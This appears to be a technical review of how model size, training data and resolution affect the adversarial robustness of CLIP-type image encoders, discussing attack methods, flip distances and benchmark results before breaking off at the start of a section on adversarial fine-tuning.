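# How model size and training data affect the adversarial robustness of CLIP-type image encoders

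## CLIP-type encoders and how attacks on them are measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers (a vector), and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Training pushes the networks to give an image and its caption similar vectors. OpenAI published the method in 2021, and other groups have since released many encoders of the same kind, including OpenCLIP, SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP and DFN. The term "CLIP-type encoder" covers all of these. People use them to sort and search images, and many language models that accept pictures, such as LLaVA, use one to process images.

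Like other image networks, CLIP-type encoders make mistakes on adversarial images, which someone has altered to produce a wrong answer, usually too slightly for a person to notice. The encoders get better at their ordinary work as they grow and see more data, but it is much less clear whether they also get harder to fool. The answer may differ between ordinary encoders, which never saw an adversarial image in training, and adversarially trained encoders, which developers attacked during training and trained on the resulting images.

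### From captions to labels

The training data are images from the web with the text that accompanied them. In the procedure that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe, each training step takes a batch of $N$ such pairs. The encoders turn every image and every caption into a vector of length 1, so the dot product of image $i$ and caption $j$ is their cosine similarity $s_{ij}$, a number between −1 and 1. Only $N$ of the $N^2$ possible pairings are real. The loss for image $i$ is

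$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{a s_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is a softmax. It converts the image's similarities to all $N$ captions into positive numbers that sum to 1, which one can read as the probability that the model gives to each caption, and the loss is small when the true caption gets nearly all of it. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption over all the images, and the total averages the two. The multiplier $a$ is itself a learned number. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had to pick out its caption from 32,767 wrong ones. (SigLIP later replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no judgement on every pairing.)

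This procedure doesn't involve a fixed list of classes. To classify an image "zero-shot" (with no training on the task), one writes a sentence for each class, encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Suppose a photo of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "A photo of a cat" and 0.24 with "A photo of a dog" (made-up but plausible numbers). Multiplying by 100 gives 27 and 24, and the softmax gives the cat a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 95%.

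The decision is less secure than that 95% suggests. The label depends only on which cosine is larger, so an attacker has to close a gap of just 0.03. If a perturbation moves the two similarities to 0.25 and 0.26, the model predicts "dog" with 73% confidence. The text vectors stay fixed, so the attack works entirely through the image encoder.

ImageNet, the usual test, has 1,000 classes, and the attacker only needs to get the image classified as the closest of the 999 wrong ones. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the sentences that contain the class names. Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 points of ImageNet accuracy by putting class names into sentences and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Two studies of the same encoder can therefore start from somewhat different clean accuracies.

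### Sizes, training sets and the trouble with public checkpoints

Most of the encoders are vision transformers (ViT), and a name such as ViT-B/32 gives the size class (B for "base") and the patch size. The network cuts the image into square patches, here 32 pixels on a side, and processes each patch as one token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 49 patches of side 32, 196 of side 16, or 256 of side 14. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights, but ViT-B/16 does about four times the computation per image because it handles four times as many patches. Raising the resolution also increases the number of patches and therefore the computation. An image of 336 × 336 pixels yields 576 patches of side 14.

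Parameter counts in this literature are often confusing because some include the text encoder and some do not. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) gives totals that cover both encoders. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) and *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) count the image encoder separately, which is more relevant to attacks on images. The last two columns below describe the OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset.

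| Encoder | Patches at 224 pixels | Image encoder | Both encoders | Samples seen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 88M | 151M | 34B | 66.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 86M | 150M | 34B | 70.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 304M | 428M | 34B | 75.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 256 | 632M | 986M | 34B | 78.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 256 | 1.01B | 1.37B | 13B | 76.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 256 | 1.84B | 2.54B | 32B plus fine-tuning | 80.1% |

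"Samples seen" is the number of image-text pairs processed in training, counting repeats. Papers often write the last encoder as ViT-G/14, which differs from ViT-g/14 only by a capital letter. The name "bigG" distinguishes the two.

The training sets that come up most often are these:

- **OpenAI's set**: 400 million pairs, never released. Radford and colleagues looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.
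- **LAION-400M and LAION-2B**: about 407 million and 2.3 billion English pairs, both public. LAION, a non-profit, took them from a large crawl of the web and kept the pairs that OpenAI's own ViT-B/32 scored as a good match.
- **DataComp-1B**: about 1.4 billion pairs, public, the product of a research competition in filtering web data.
- **DFN**: sets of roughly 2 and 5 billion pairs, picked by a "data filtering network" that Apple researchers trained for the purpose.
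- **WebLI**: Google's private set. Cherti and colleagues list it at 29 billion pairs, but that figure seems to count text that software read off the images. The set has roughly 10 billion images and 12 billion captions.

Researchers could isolate the effect of model size on robustness by training encoders of several sizes on the same data, for the same number of samples and at the same resolution, and then attacking them all. This is expensive, and attack studies mostly use existing encoders that were trained for other purposes. Across those encoders, model size, training data, number of samples and resolution tend to change together.

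The clearest case is ViT-g/14. Beaumont reports that it trained for only about a third as many epochs (passes through the data) as the L/14 and H/14 encoders released alongside it, a choice made to fix unstable training at lower cost. It ended up less accurate than the smaller H/14, though Cherti and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 79.1% accuracy with the full 34 billion samples. If g/14 turns out easier or harder to fool than H/14, we couldn't tell from that comparison whether the cause was its size or its short training. Its batches were also smaller, but this probably matters little, because batch size changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points in control experiments by Cherti and colleagues.

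Training data can matter more than model size. *CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) reports that an OpenCLIP L/14 trained on DataComp-1B scores 79.2% on ImageNet, while an H/14 with twice the parameters, trained on LAION-2B with two and a half times as many samples seen, scores 78.0%. Encoders also differ in less obvious ways in how they were trained. OpenAI's strongest encoder is an L/14 trained for one extra epoch at 336 pixels. The bigG encoder skipped half of the patches during most of its training, and its final weights are an average of three separate fine-tuning runs.

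Cherti and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment, for ordinary accuracy. They trained B/32, B/16 and L/14 on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs, for 3, 13 and 34 billion samples, in every combination. For B/32 at 13 billion samples, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B changed ImageNet accuracy from 63.2% to 62.5%. At 34 billion samples, the same move raised it from 64.1% to 66.5%. The benefit of more data therefore depended on the number of training samples, and there is little reason to expect robustness to be simpler.

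When all three factors grow together, though, clean accuracy improves predictably. Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law in which each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the ImageNet error by about 22%. They forecast 80.5% accuracy for bigG at 34 billion samples, and Wortsman later measured 80.1%. Accuracy on natural image shifts (sketches, artistic renditions, newly collected photos, objects at odd angles) closely follows clean accuracy, rising from an average of 52.5% for B/32 to 71.1% for H/14. These gains raised hopes for worst-case robustness, but the shifted images were not computed from the weights of the encoder under test, as an attacker's images are.

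### How an attack works

An attack needs a rule about how much it may change. The most common one is the $\ell_\infty$ budget, written ε: no colour channel of any pixel may move by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 4/255 lets a channel at brightness 120 end up anywhere between 116 and 124. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, define a successful attack on a zero-shot classifier as any valid image $z$ with

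$$\arg\max_k \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k)) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$. They call 4/255 standard for ImageNet. Work on CLIP often uses less: the evaluations in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) are at 1/255 and 2/255. Budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 count as standard in what follows, and budgets of 1/255 or less as tiny.

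Changing each channel value by one brightness level can matter because many small effects add up. At 224 pixels, the cat photo has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 channel values, and moving each by 1/255 in the direction that helps the attacker gives a total movement of about 590. The gap of 0.03 therefore closes if it shrinks by only about 0.00005, on average, per unit of movement in a single value. At 336 pixels there are 2.25 times as many values to move, so the same ε lets the attacker change the gap more unless the encoder's sensitivity to each value shrinks to match. This is one reason to treat resolution as a confound.

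The arithmetic assumes that the encoder responds linearly, which holds only very close to the original image. An attack that takes a single step on this assumption, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), therefore often misses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version the standard tool. It is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's weights and gradients, and its name is projected gradient descent (PGD):

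1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the loss for the true label, and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Push any value that has left the budget, or the valid range of brightness, back to the nearest permitted value (the "projection").
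5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$. With a budget of 2/255 and a step of 1/255, a channel that starts at 120 and is pushed upward at every step goes to 121, then 122, and stays there.

The user must choose PGD's step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. Croce and Hein (2020) removed this choice with Auto-PGD (APGD), introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, adds some momentum from the previous move, and checks its progress at set iterations (22, 41 and 57 of a 100-step run, then at shorter intervals). At a checkpoint, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size was not reduced at the last checkpoint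 and the best loss has not improved since. The search is therefore broad at first and more local later.

AutoAttack, from the same paper, runs four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual classification loss;
- APGD on a second loss that does not change when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
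- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It is still commonly used; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) chooses it for its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, however, the name refers to a version with only the two kinds of APGD.

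### Why weak attacks mislead, and what the scores mean

A model that withstands one attack on an image may still fail under another, so measured robustness is always an upper bound, and it can be a very loose one. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences and found lower robustness than originally reported in all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. The robustness of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Another model, for small colour photos, had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the other loss.

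Failures like that second one can occur when a model is very confident. When the true class has a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost exactly 0, and rounding can make it 0. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the perturbation would make the model misclassify the image. This can happen with CLIP-type classifiers because they multiply cosine similarities by up to 100. With a multiplier of 100, if the true class leads its rival by 0.2 in cosine similarity, an unusually large margin, the rival's probability is about $e^{-20}$, too small for 16-bit arithmetic to represent. Schlarmann and colleagues, attacking language models that use CLIP, first ran an attack that needed little compute in 16-bit precision, then repeated it in 32-bit on the images that had survived, because higher precision makes the attack stronger.

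An attack can also fail because it is stopped too early. In a small demonstration in *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023), a gradient-sign attack pushed CLIP towards a chosen wrong class. After 60 steps the true class was still just ahead, with a probability of 0.218 against 0.214, so a test limited to 60 steps would have counted the attack as a failure. After 80 steps the wrong class led by 0.334 to 0.181.

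If larger encoders merely take more steps to break, robustness will appear to rise with size under a short attack but not under a longer one. Evidence that scale improves robustness should therefore count for much more if it holds under AutoAttack, or at least a long APGD run, than if it rests on ten steps of PGD.

Papers also report the outcome in two different ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns wrong. If the attack leaves the initially wrong images alone, the two are linked:

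$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Out of 1,000 images, a small encoder might classify 600 correctly and a large encoder 800. If an attack then causes errors on 540 of the 600 and 720 of the 800, its success rate is 90% for both encoders. Robust accuracy is still higher for the large encoder, at 8% rather than 6%, because it classified more images correctly before the attack. Since clean accuracy reliably rises with scale, robust accuracy should also rise somewhat even if scale does nothing for robustness.

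Both scores also stop distinguishing between encoders once the budget is large enough for attacks to succeed on nearly every image, because every encoder then scores near zero, whatever its size. One can use smaller budgets, or drop the fixed budget and measure each image's flip distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

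## How small a perturbation fools a ViT-B encoder

About a week after OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, Stanislav Fort reported in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that the model's labels were very easy to flip. Fort tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "airplane", and it labelled 87.37% of them correctly. To attack an image, Fort picked a wrong class and repeatedly nudged the pixels along the gradient that made this class more likely. Fewer than 100 steps were typically enough to push the wrong class above 90% probability, and the picture still looked much the same to a person.

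The altered images still fooled the model when Fort reworded the classes. An airplane image altered to match "frog" also matched "toad", and another altered to match "deer" also matched a long description of an antlered forest animal, although such vague descriptions worked much less reliably. The attack therefore moves the image vector towards a region of related texts rather than a single text vector, so rewording the classes offers little protection.

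Fort set no budget, so the demonstration leaves open how small a perturbation can be and still flip the label.

### Flip distances in the RoZ benchmark

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured how small a perturbation fools six of the encoders that OpenAI released in 2021 and 2022. Two were the vision transformers ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The other four were ResNets, an older kind of image network, including ResNet50x4 and ResNet50x16, which use roughly 4 and 16 times the computation of ResNet50. The benchmark, RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), used 1,000 random ImageNet images and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

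Its four white-box attacks were FGSM, which takes a single step; BIM, which is PGD started from the original image; MIM, which adds momentum to BIM; and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For each attack, Wang and colleagues reported the median flip distance and the accuracy at a budget of 8/255. They gave most of the distances to three decimal places, and BIM and MIM came out at 0.001 for every CLIP encoder on ImageNet. The DeepFool figures are finer:

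| CLIP encoder | Median flip distance, ImageNet | The same, in brightness levels | Median flip distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0002 | 0.05/255 | 0.0002 |
| ResNet101 | 0.0003 | 0.08/255 | 0.0004 |
| ResNet50x4 | 0.0003 | 0.08/255 | 0.0003 |
| ResNet50x16 | 0.0005 | 0.13/255 | 0.0003 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0008 | 0.20/255 | 0.0020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0009 | 0.23/255 | 0.0020 |

When Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written class sentences with automatically generated ones, the ViT figures on ImageNet rose only to 0.0009 and 0.0010 (0.26/255).

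The conversion to brightness levels assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and other numbers in the study support this. A transfer version of MIM against a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet had a median distance of 0.030 and left 47.9% of images correct at a budget of 8/255, or 0.0314. A transfer version of FGSM against a ResNet101 had a median of 0.035 and left 52.0% correct. If the distances and the budget are in the same units, the median should be just below the budget when slightly under half the images stay correct and just above it when slightly over half do, as it is here.

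The same check exposes a complication. The halfway point is half of all images, so the images that a model got wrong before any attack seem to enter the median with a flip distance of zero. ViT-B/32 labels 63.4% of ImageNet correctly. If the other 36.6% count as zeros, then 0.0008 is the distance below which only the most fragile fifth of its correctly labelled images fall. For ViT-B/16, with about 67% clean accuracy, 0.0009 marks off the most fragile quarter. A more accurate encoder gets a larger median on this measure even if its correct answers are no harder to flip, so the slight advantage of ViT-B/16 is not good evidence of extra robustness. (Rounding alone could also produce much of a gap between 0.0008 and 0.0009.)

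Among the ResNets, the ImageNet median grew from 0.0002 for the smallest network to 0.0005 for the largest. Clean accuracy also rose, from 59.9% to 70.7%, which explains part of the increase but probably not all of it. The larger network also takes larger images, which give the attacker more values to change. The increase is weak evidence that scale helps a little at very small distances. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the median grew from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

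Testing with FGSM alone overstates how much size improves robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM nearly doubled with size, from 35.3% for ResNet50 to 45.7% for ResNet101, 54.0% for ResNet50x4 and 62.8% for ResNet50x16. Under BIM, all four fell to zero. This is probably because 8/255 is roughly 80 to 160 times the flip distance of these networks, much too far for FGSM's single gradient step to be accurate. A single step works well over very short distances. On ImageNet, the median distance was 0.001 for every CLIP encoder under both FGSM and BIM.

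Training made a bigger difference than size. Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on classifiers with the same architectures trained on ImageNet labels. DeepFool's median distance on ImageNet was 0.0049 for ViT-B/32, six times the CLIP figure. It was 0.0040 for ViT-B/16 and 0.0020 for ResNet50, more than four times and ten times the CLIP figures. The ImageNet classifiers' higher clean accuracy explains only a modest part of the gap, but unlike CLIP, they had also learned exactly the 1,000 classes in the test. On CIFAR-10, where the comparison models had only a new final layer fitted to the task, the two ResNets trained on ImageNet were slightly easier to fool than their CLIP counterparts.

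An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so it cannot store a change of 0.2/255. An attacker who has to save the image could instead change roughly a fifth of the channel values by one full level, or fewer by picking the most sensitive ones. For saved images, 1/255 is therefore the smallest budget that matters in practice, and flip distances below it are mainly useful for comparing encoders.

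### Margin divided by sensitivity

A short calculation shows what determines the flip distance. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, define the margin over a rival class $k$ as the difference in cosine similarity:

$$m_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_y)) - \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

The label flips when this margin falls below zero for any rival. Close to the original image, the encoder behaves almost linearly, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by the sum of its effects on the individual pixel values:

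$$m_k(x+\delta) \approx m_k(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial m_k}{\partial x_i}$$

An attacker with budget ε does best by moving every value the full distance in the direction that lowers the margin, so $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$. Each value then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and all of them together lower it by ε times the sum of the $|g_i|$. This sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The margin reaches zero when

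$$\varepsilon^* \approx \min_k \frac{m_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_k(x)\|_1}$$

The flip distance therefore roughly equals the margin divided by the margin's total sensitivity to the pixels, for whichever rival class gives the smallest ratio. That class may not have the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can be easier to reach if pixel changes move the image vector more readily toward it.

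CLIP's learned multiplier $a$, often called the temperature (strictly, the temperature is $1/a$), doesn't appear in the result. The scores that go into the softmax are $a$ times the cosines, so the margin becomes $a\,m_k$ and its gradient becomes $a\,\nabla m_k$, and the two factors of $a$ cancel. If two encoders give identical cosines but one multiplies them by 100 and the other by 50, the first assigns its top class a higher probability, but both have the same flip distances. As explained earlier, a large multiplier can still weaken an attack that follows the cross-entropy loss, but it doesn't make the images harder to flip.

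The cat photo's "cat" score led its "dog" score by 0.03. If the photo's flip distance is 0.0008, its total sensitivity must be about 0.03/0.0008 = 37.5. That averages about 0.00025 for each of the 150,528 channel values, too little to notice by testing any single pixel.

DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly. It computes the ratio for the rival classes, steps towards the boundary it estimates is nearest, and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, it recalculates the gradients at the new position and steps again, up to 50 times in the RoZ study. The resulting perturbation may not be the smallest possible, so DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the true ones.

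The calculation also explains why encoders can tolerate much larger random changes. With random signs, most of the effects cancel. If all 150,528 values were equally sensitive, a random pattern would typically shift the margin about 390 times less than the worst-case pattern of the same size (roughly the square root of 150,528). In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise of up to 4/255 to unattacked images and found that CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets was 61.6%, compared with 61.5% without the noise.

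Scale could change either part of the margin-to-sensitivity ratio. A larger encoder might separate right and wrong captions by a wider margin, and it might also be more or less sensitive to individual pixels. The contrastive loss directly encourages a wider margin but contains no term for sensitivity. If an encoder widens its margins by picking up finer visual detail, its sensitivity may grow at the same rate, leaving its flip distances unchanged.

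### What survives at 1/255 and at 4/255

Most later work on CLIP uses a fixed perturbation budget instead of measuring flip distances. Xing and colleagues attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports closely matching results for ViT-B/32 at 1/255. The table lists some of Xing and colleagues' figures. "Survivors" is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that are still classified correctly at 1/255.

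| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Survivors at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 101 | 85.7% | 14.7% | 17% | 0.59% |
| STL-10 (animals, vehicles) | 10 | 96.4% | 11.0% | 11% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.7% | 1.15% | 1.9% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 10 | 85.1% | 0.74% | 0.9% | 0.43% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 101 | 83.9% | 0.70% | 0.8% | 0.00% |
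| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 42.6% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.00% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 196 | 52.0% | 0.02% | <0.1% | 0.00% |

Across all 16 datasets, robust accuracy averaged 2.7% at 1/255 and 0.09% at 4/255.

The number of classes explains little of the difference in robustness between these datasets. Caltech101 has ten times as many classes as EuroSAT, and so more wrong answers for an attack to reach, yet a far larger share of its images survive. A more plausible explanation is the size of the margin between the right caption and its nearest rival. The objects in Caltech101 mostly look quite different from one another and resemble the photos people put on the web with captions, so this margin is probably large. In Stanford Cars, the nearest rival is often a similar car from the same manufacturer.

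CIFAR-10 and STL-10 make a cleaner comparison because they share nine of their ten classes. Robust accuracy at 1/255 is still 15 times higher on STL-10, so most of the gap must come from the images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10 images are 96. CLIP's standard preprocessing enlarges both to 224, which leaves the CIFAR-10 images very blurry. The blurry images probably give the encoder less information, which would shrink the margins, but nobody seems to have measured the margins and sensitivities separately for the two datasets.

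This is in some tension with the RoZ study, where the ViT encoders had larger flip distances on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Part of the reason is that CLIP labels more of CIFAR-10 correctly, so fewer zeros enter the median. Another possible reason is when the attacker perturbs the image. An attacker who perturbs a CIFAR-10 image before enlarging it controls only 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 afterwards. Whatever the cause, a robustness figure for CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to robustness on ImageNet, and a comparison of encoders should keep the dataset and preprocessing fixed.

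Xing and colleagues repeated the 1/255 test with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which usually works on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, instead of the cross-entropy loss. It was slightly weaker than PGD overall, leaving accuracy at 12.2% on STL-10 and 20.9% on Caltech101. Ten-step PGD is a fairly light attack, and a longer run or AutoAttack would probably lower the 1/255 figures further.

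At 4/255, the few remaining correct answers look like failures of the attack. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a second measurement with ten-step PGD, in which accuracy was 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.04% on STL-10 and 0.06% on average over the same 16 datasets. A slightly different run would therefore probably have caused errors on the 0.43% of CIFAR-10 images that Xing and colleagues found were still classified correctly.

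### Why a doubled flip distance can go unseen

If a larger encoder did have longer flip distances, a fixed-budget test would detect this only at some budgets. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Assume that the flip distances of correctly labelled images follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median be $M$ and let the standard deviation of the natural logarithm (the log-spread) be 0.7. About two thirds of images then have flip distances between half the median and twice the median. The share of images that survive a perfect attack with budget ε is

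$$S(\varepsilon) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(\varepsilon / M)}{0.7}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now compare an encoder whose median is 0.25/255 with one whose median is twice as large:

| Budget | Survivors, median 0.25/255 | Survivors, median 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.5/255 | 16% | 50% |
| 1/255 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 2/255 | 0.15% | 2.4% |
| 4/255 | 0.004% | 0.15% |

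The second encoder is ahead by 34 percentage points at 0.25/255 but by just over two points at 2/255, and at 4/255 both would appear as zero in most tables. Its flip distances are twice as long as the first encoder's in every row, but at the larger budgets this changes the result only for the rare images with unusually long flip distances.

The assumed values give results close to those of ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. Under them, 2.4% of correctly classified images remain so at 1/255, compared with 1.9% from Xing and colleagues' figures. But the true distribution may have a different shape, especially in the tail, which strongly affects the predictions for 2/255 and above. With a wider spread, a doubling would still be visible at larger budgets.

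Under the same assumption, the difference in clean accuracy alone would make the reported RoZ median roughly 10% higher for ViT-B/16 than for ViT-B/32, even if the two models had identical flip distances on the images they label correctly. This would raise the median from 0.0008 to about 0.0009, which is the difference Wang and colleagues found.

A score of zero at a standard budget therefore does not rule out an effect of scale on flip distance. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests the larger encoders ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 at 2/255, where near-zero scores would be compatible with a modest improvement over ViT-B. But an improvement that disappears at 2/255 is of little use as a defence, since a perturbation of two brightness levels is still very hard to see.

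### Three encoder sizes at 1/255

Zhu and colleagues report one of the few comparisons of ordinary encoders at a tiny perturbation budget. They attacked three of OpenAI's encoders with ten-step PGD at 1/255 on ImageNet, ImageNet variants (such as sketches and artistic renditions) and nine other datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | Nine other datasets |
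|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 62.1% → 1.1% | 47.6% → 3.0% | 59.5% → 2.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6% → 0.2% | 57.3% → 1.5% | 63.6% → 0.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.9% → 2.5% | 69.6% → 4.8% | 70.4% → 3.5% |

This comparison is better controlled than most because OpenAI trained all three models on the same 400 million image-text pairs for the same number of epochs. Clean accuracy rises steadily down the table, but robust accuracy falls and then rises in all three columns.

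ViT-B/16 has almost the same number of weights as ViT-B/32 but processes four times as many patches. On ImageNet, 0.3% of its correctly classified images survive the attack, compared with 1.8% for ViT-B/32. Smaller patches may make the encoder more sensitive to fine pixel patterns, but comparing two encoders can't establish that. The comparison does contradict any simple rule that more computation per image brings more robustness, and it is another reason not to read the RoZ medians as an advantage for ViT-B/16.

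ViT-L/14's image encoder has about 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-B/16's and uses slightly smaller patches. Of the ImageNet images it labels correctly, 3.4% are still labelled correctly under attack, so its higher robust accuracy does not come only from higher clean accuracy. Under the log-normal assumption with a spread of 0.7, the surviving shares correspond to median flip distances of about 0.23/255 for ViT-B/32, 0.15/255 for ViT-B/16 and 0.28/255 for ViT-L/14. By these estimates, ViT-L/14's median flip distance is almost twice that of ViT-B/16 but only about a fifth larger than that of ViT-B/32.

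The gains are small enough for the choice of attack to matter. For example, ViT-L/14's 1.4-point lead over ViT-B/32 on ImageNet could shrink or vanish if the attack ran for more than ten steps. Measuring flip distances for all three encoders, using only images that each one labels correctly, would be a much better test. Testing budgets of 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 would also help, since many more images should keep their correct labels there.

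*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also covers several CLIP architectures at 1/255, including ViT-B/32, a ViT-L and ResNet50, but after adversarial fine-tuning, which directly changes the encoder's sensitivity. No published comparison of CLIP-type encoders at 1/255 or below appears to vary the training data while keeping the architecture fixed. The closest is the RoZ comparison of CLIP with ImageNet-trained classifiers, but their training images, labels and loss all differ.

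## ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g under the same attack, before and after adversarial fine-tuning

The largest encoder in the comparison at 1/255 was OpenAI's ViT-L/14. *Robustness in Both Domains* adds two larger OpenCLIP encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, and attacks all three at 2/255. The attack is also stronger than ten-step PGD because it combines the two kinds of APGD from AutoAttack. Before the attack, L/14 labels 76.4% of the ImageNet images correctly, H/14 77.2% and g/14 77.8%. Under attack, all three score 0.0%.

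### Zeros at every size

Smaller encoders also score 0.0% at 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for three encoders trained on LAION-2B: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of similar size. In total, seven ordinary encoders from two training sets score 0.0%. Their clean accuracies range from 62% to 78%, and the largest has about 12 times as many weights as the smallest.

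A stronger attack could lower a high score but not a score of zero, so the zero can be trusted even if the attack was weak. Scaling an ordinary encoder to a billion weights therefore gives no useful protection on ImageNet against perturbations of 2/255.

The 0.0% scores can't be used to rank the encoders. H/14 could have the same median flip distance as the one estimated for ViT-B/16 (0.15/255), or twice that, and score 0.0% at this budget either way. The scores do limit how robust any of the encoders could be. Suppose the attack ran on 1,000 ImageNet images, the number that *Robustness in Both Domains* gives for its other datasets. Zero survivors would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true survival rate of up to 0.3%. Under the earlier log-normal assumption, with a spread of 0.7, that rate corresponds to a median flip distance of about 0.3/255. A median of 0.5/255 would have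 left around 18 survivors, so an improvement that large seems unlikely.

On 1,000 images from each of 13 other datasets, a few images survive the attack. H/14 still labels three images from CIFAR-10 and two from CIFAR-100 (similar tiny photographs in 100 classes) correctly, g/14 one from CIFAR-10 and two from CIFAR-100, and L/14 none. Eight survivors out of about 29,000 images labelled correctly before the attack are too few to support a ranking. They may also be failures of the attack, as the last CIFAR-10 survivors at 4/255 seemed to be.

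Even if the scores had clearly differed, the difference would have been hard to attribute to size, because no two of the three encoders differ only in size. L/14 was trained on OpenAI's own dataset, with about 13 billion samples seen. H/14 and g/14 were both trained on LAION-2B, but g/14 had a much shorter training run.

### How adversarial fine-tuning works

Adversarial fine-tuning briefly trains a standard pretrained encoder on images altered to fool it. Most of this work on CLIP uses one of two objectives, TeCoA or FARE.

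TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the encoder to keep the right label. For images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it solves

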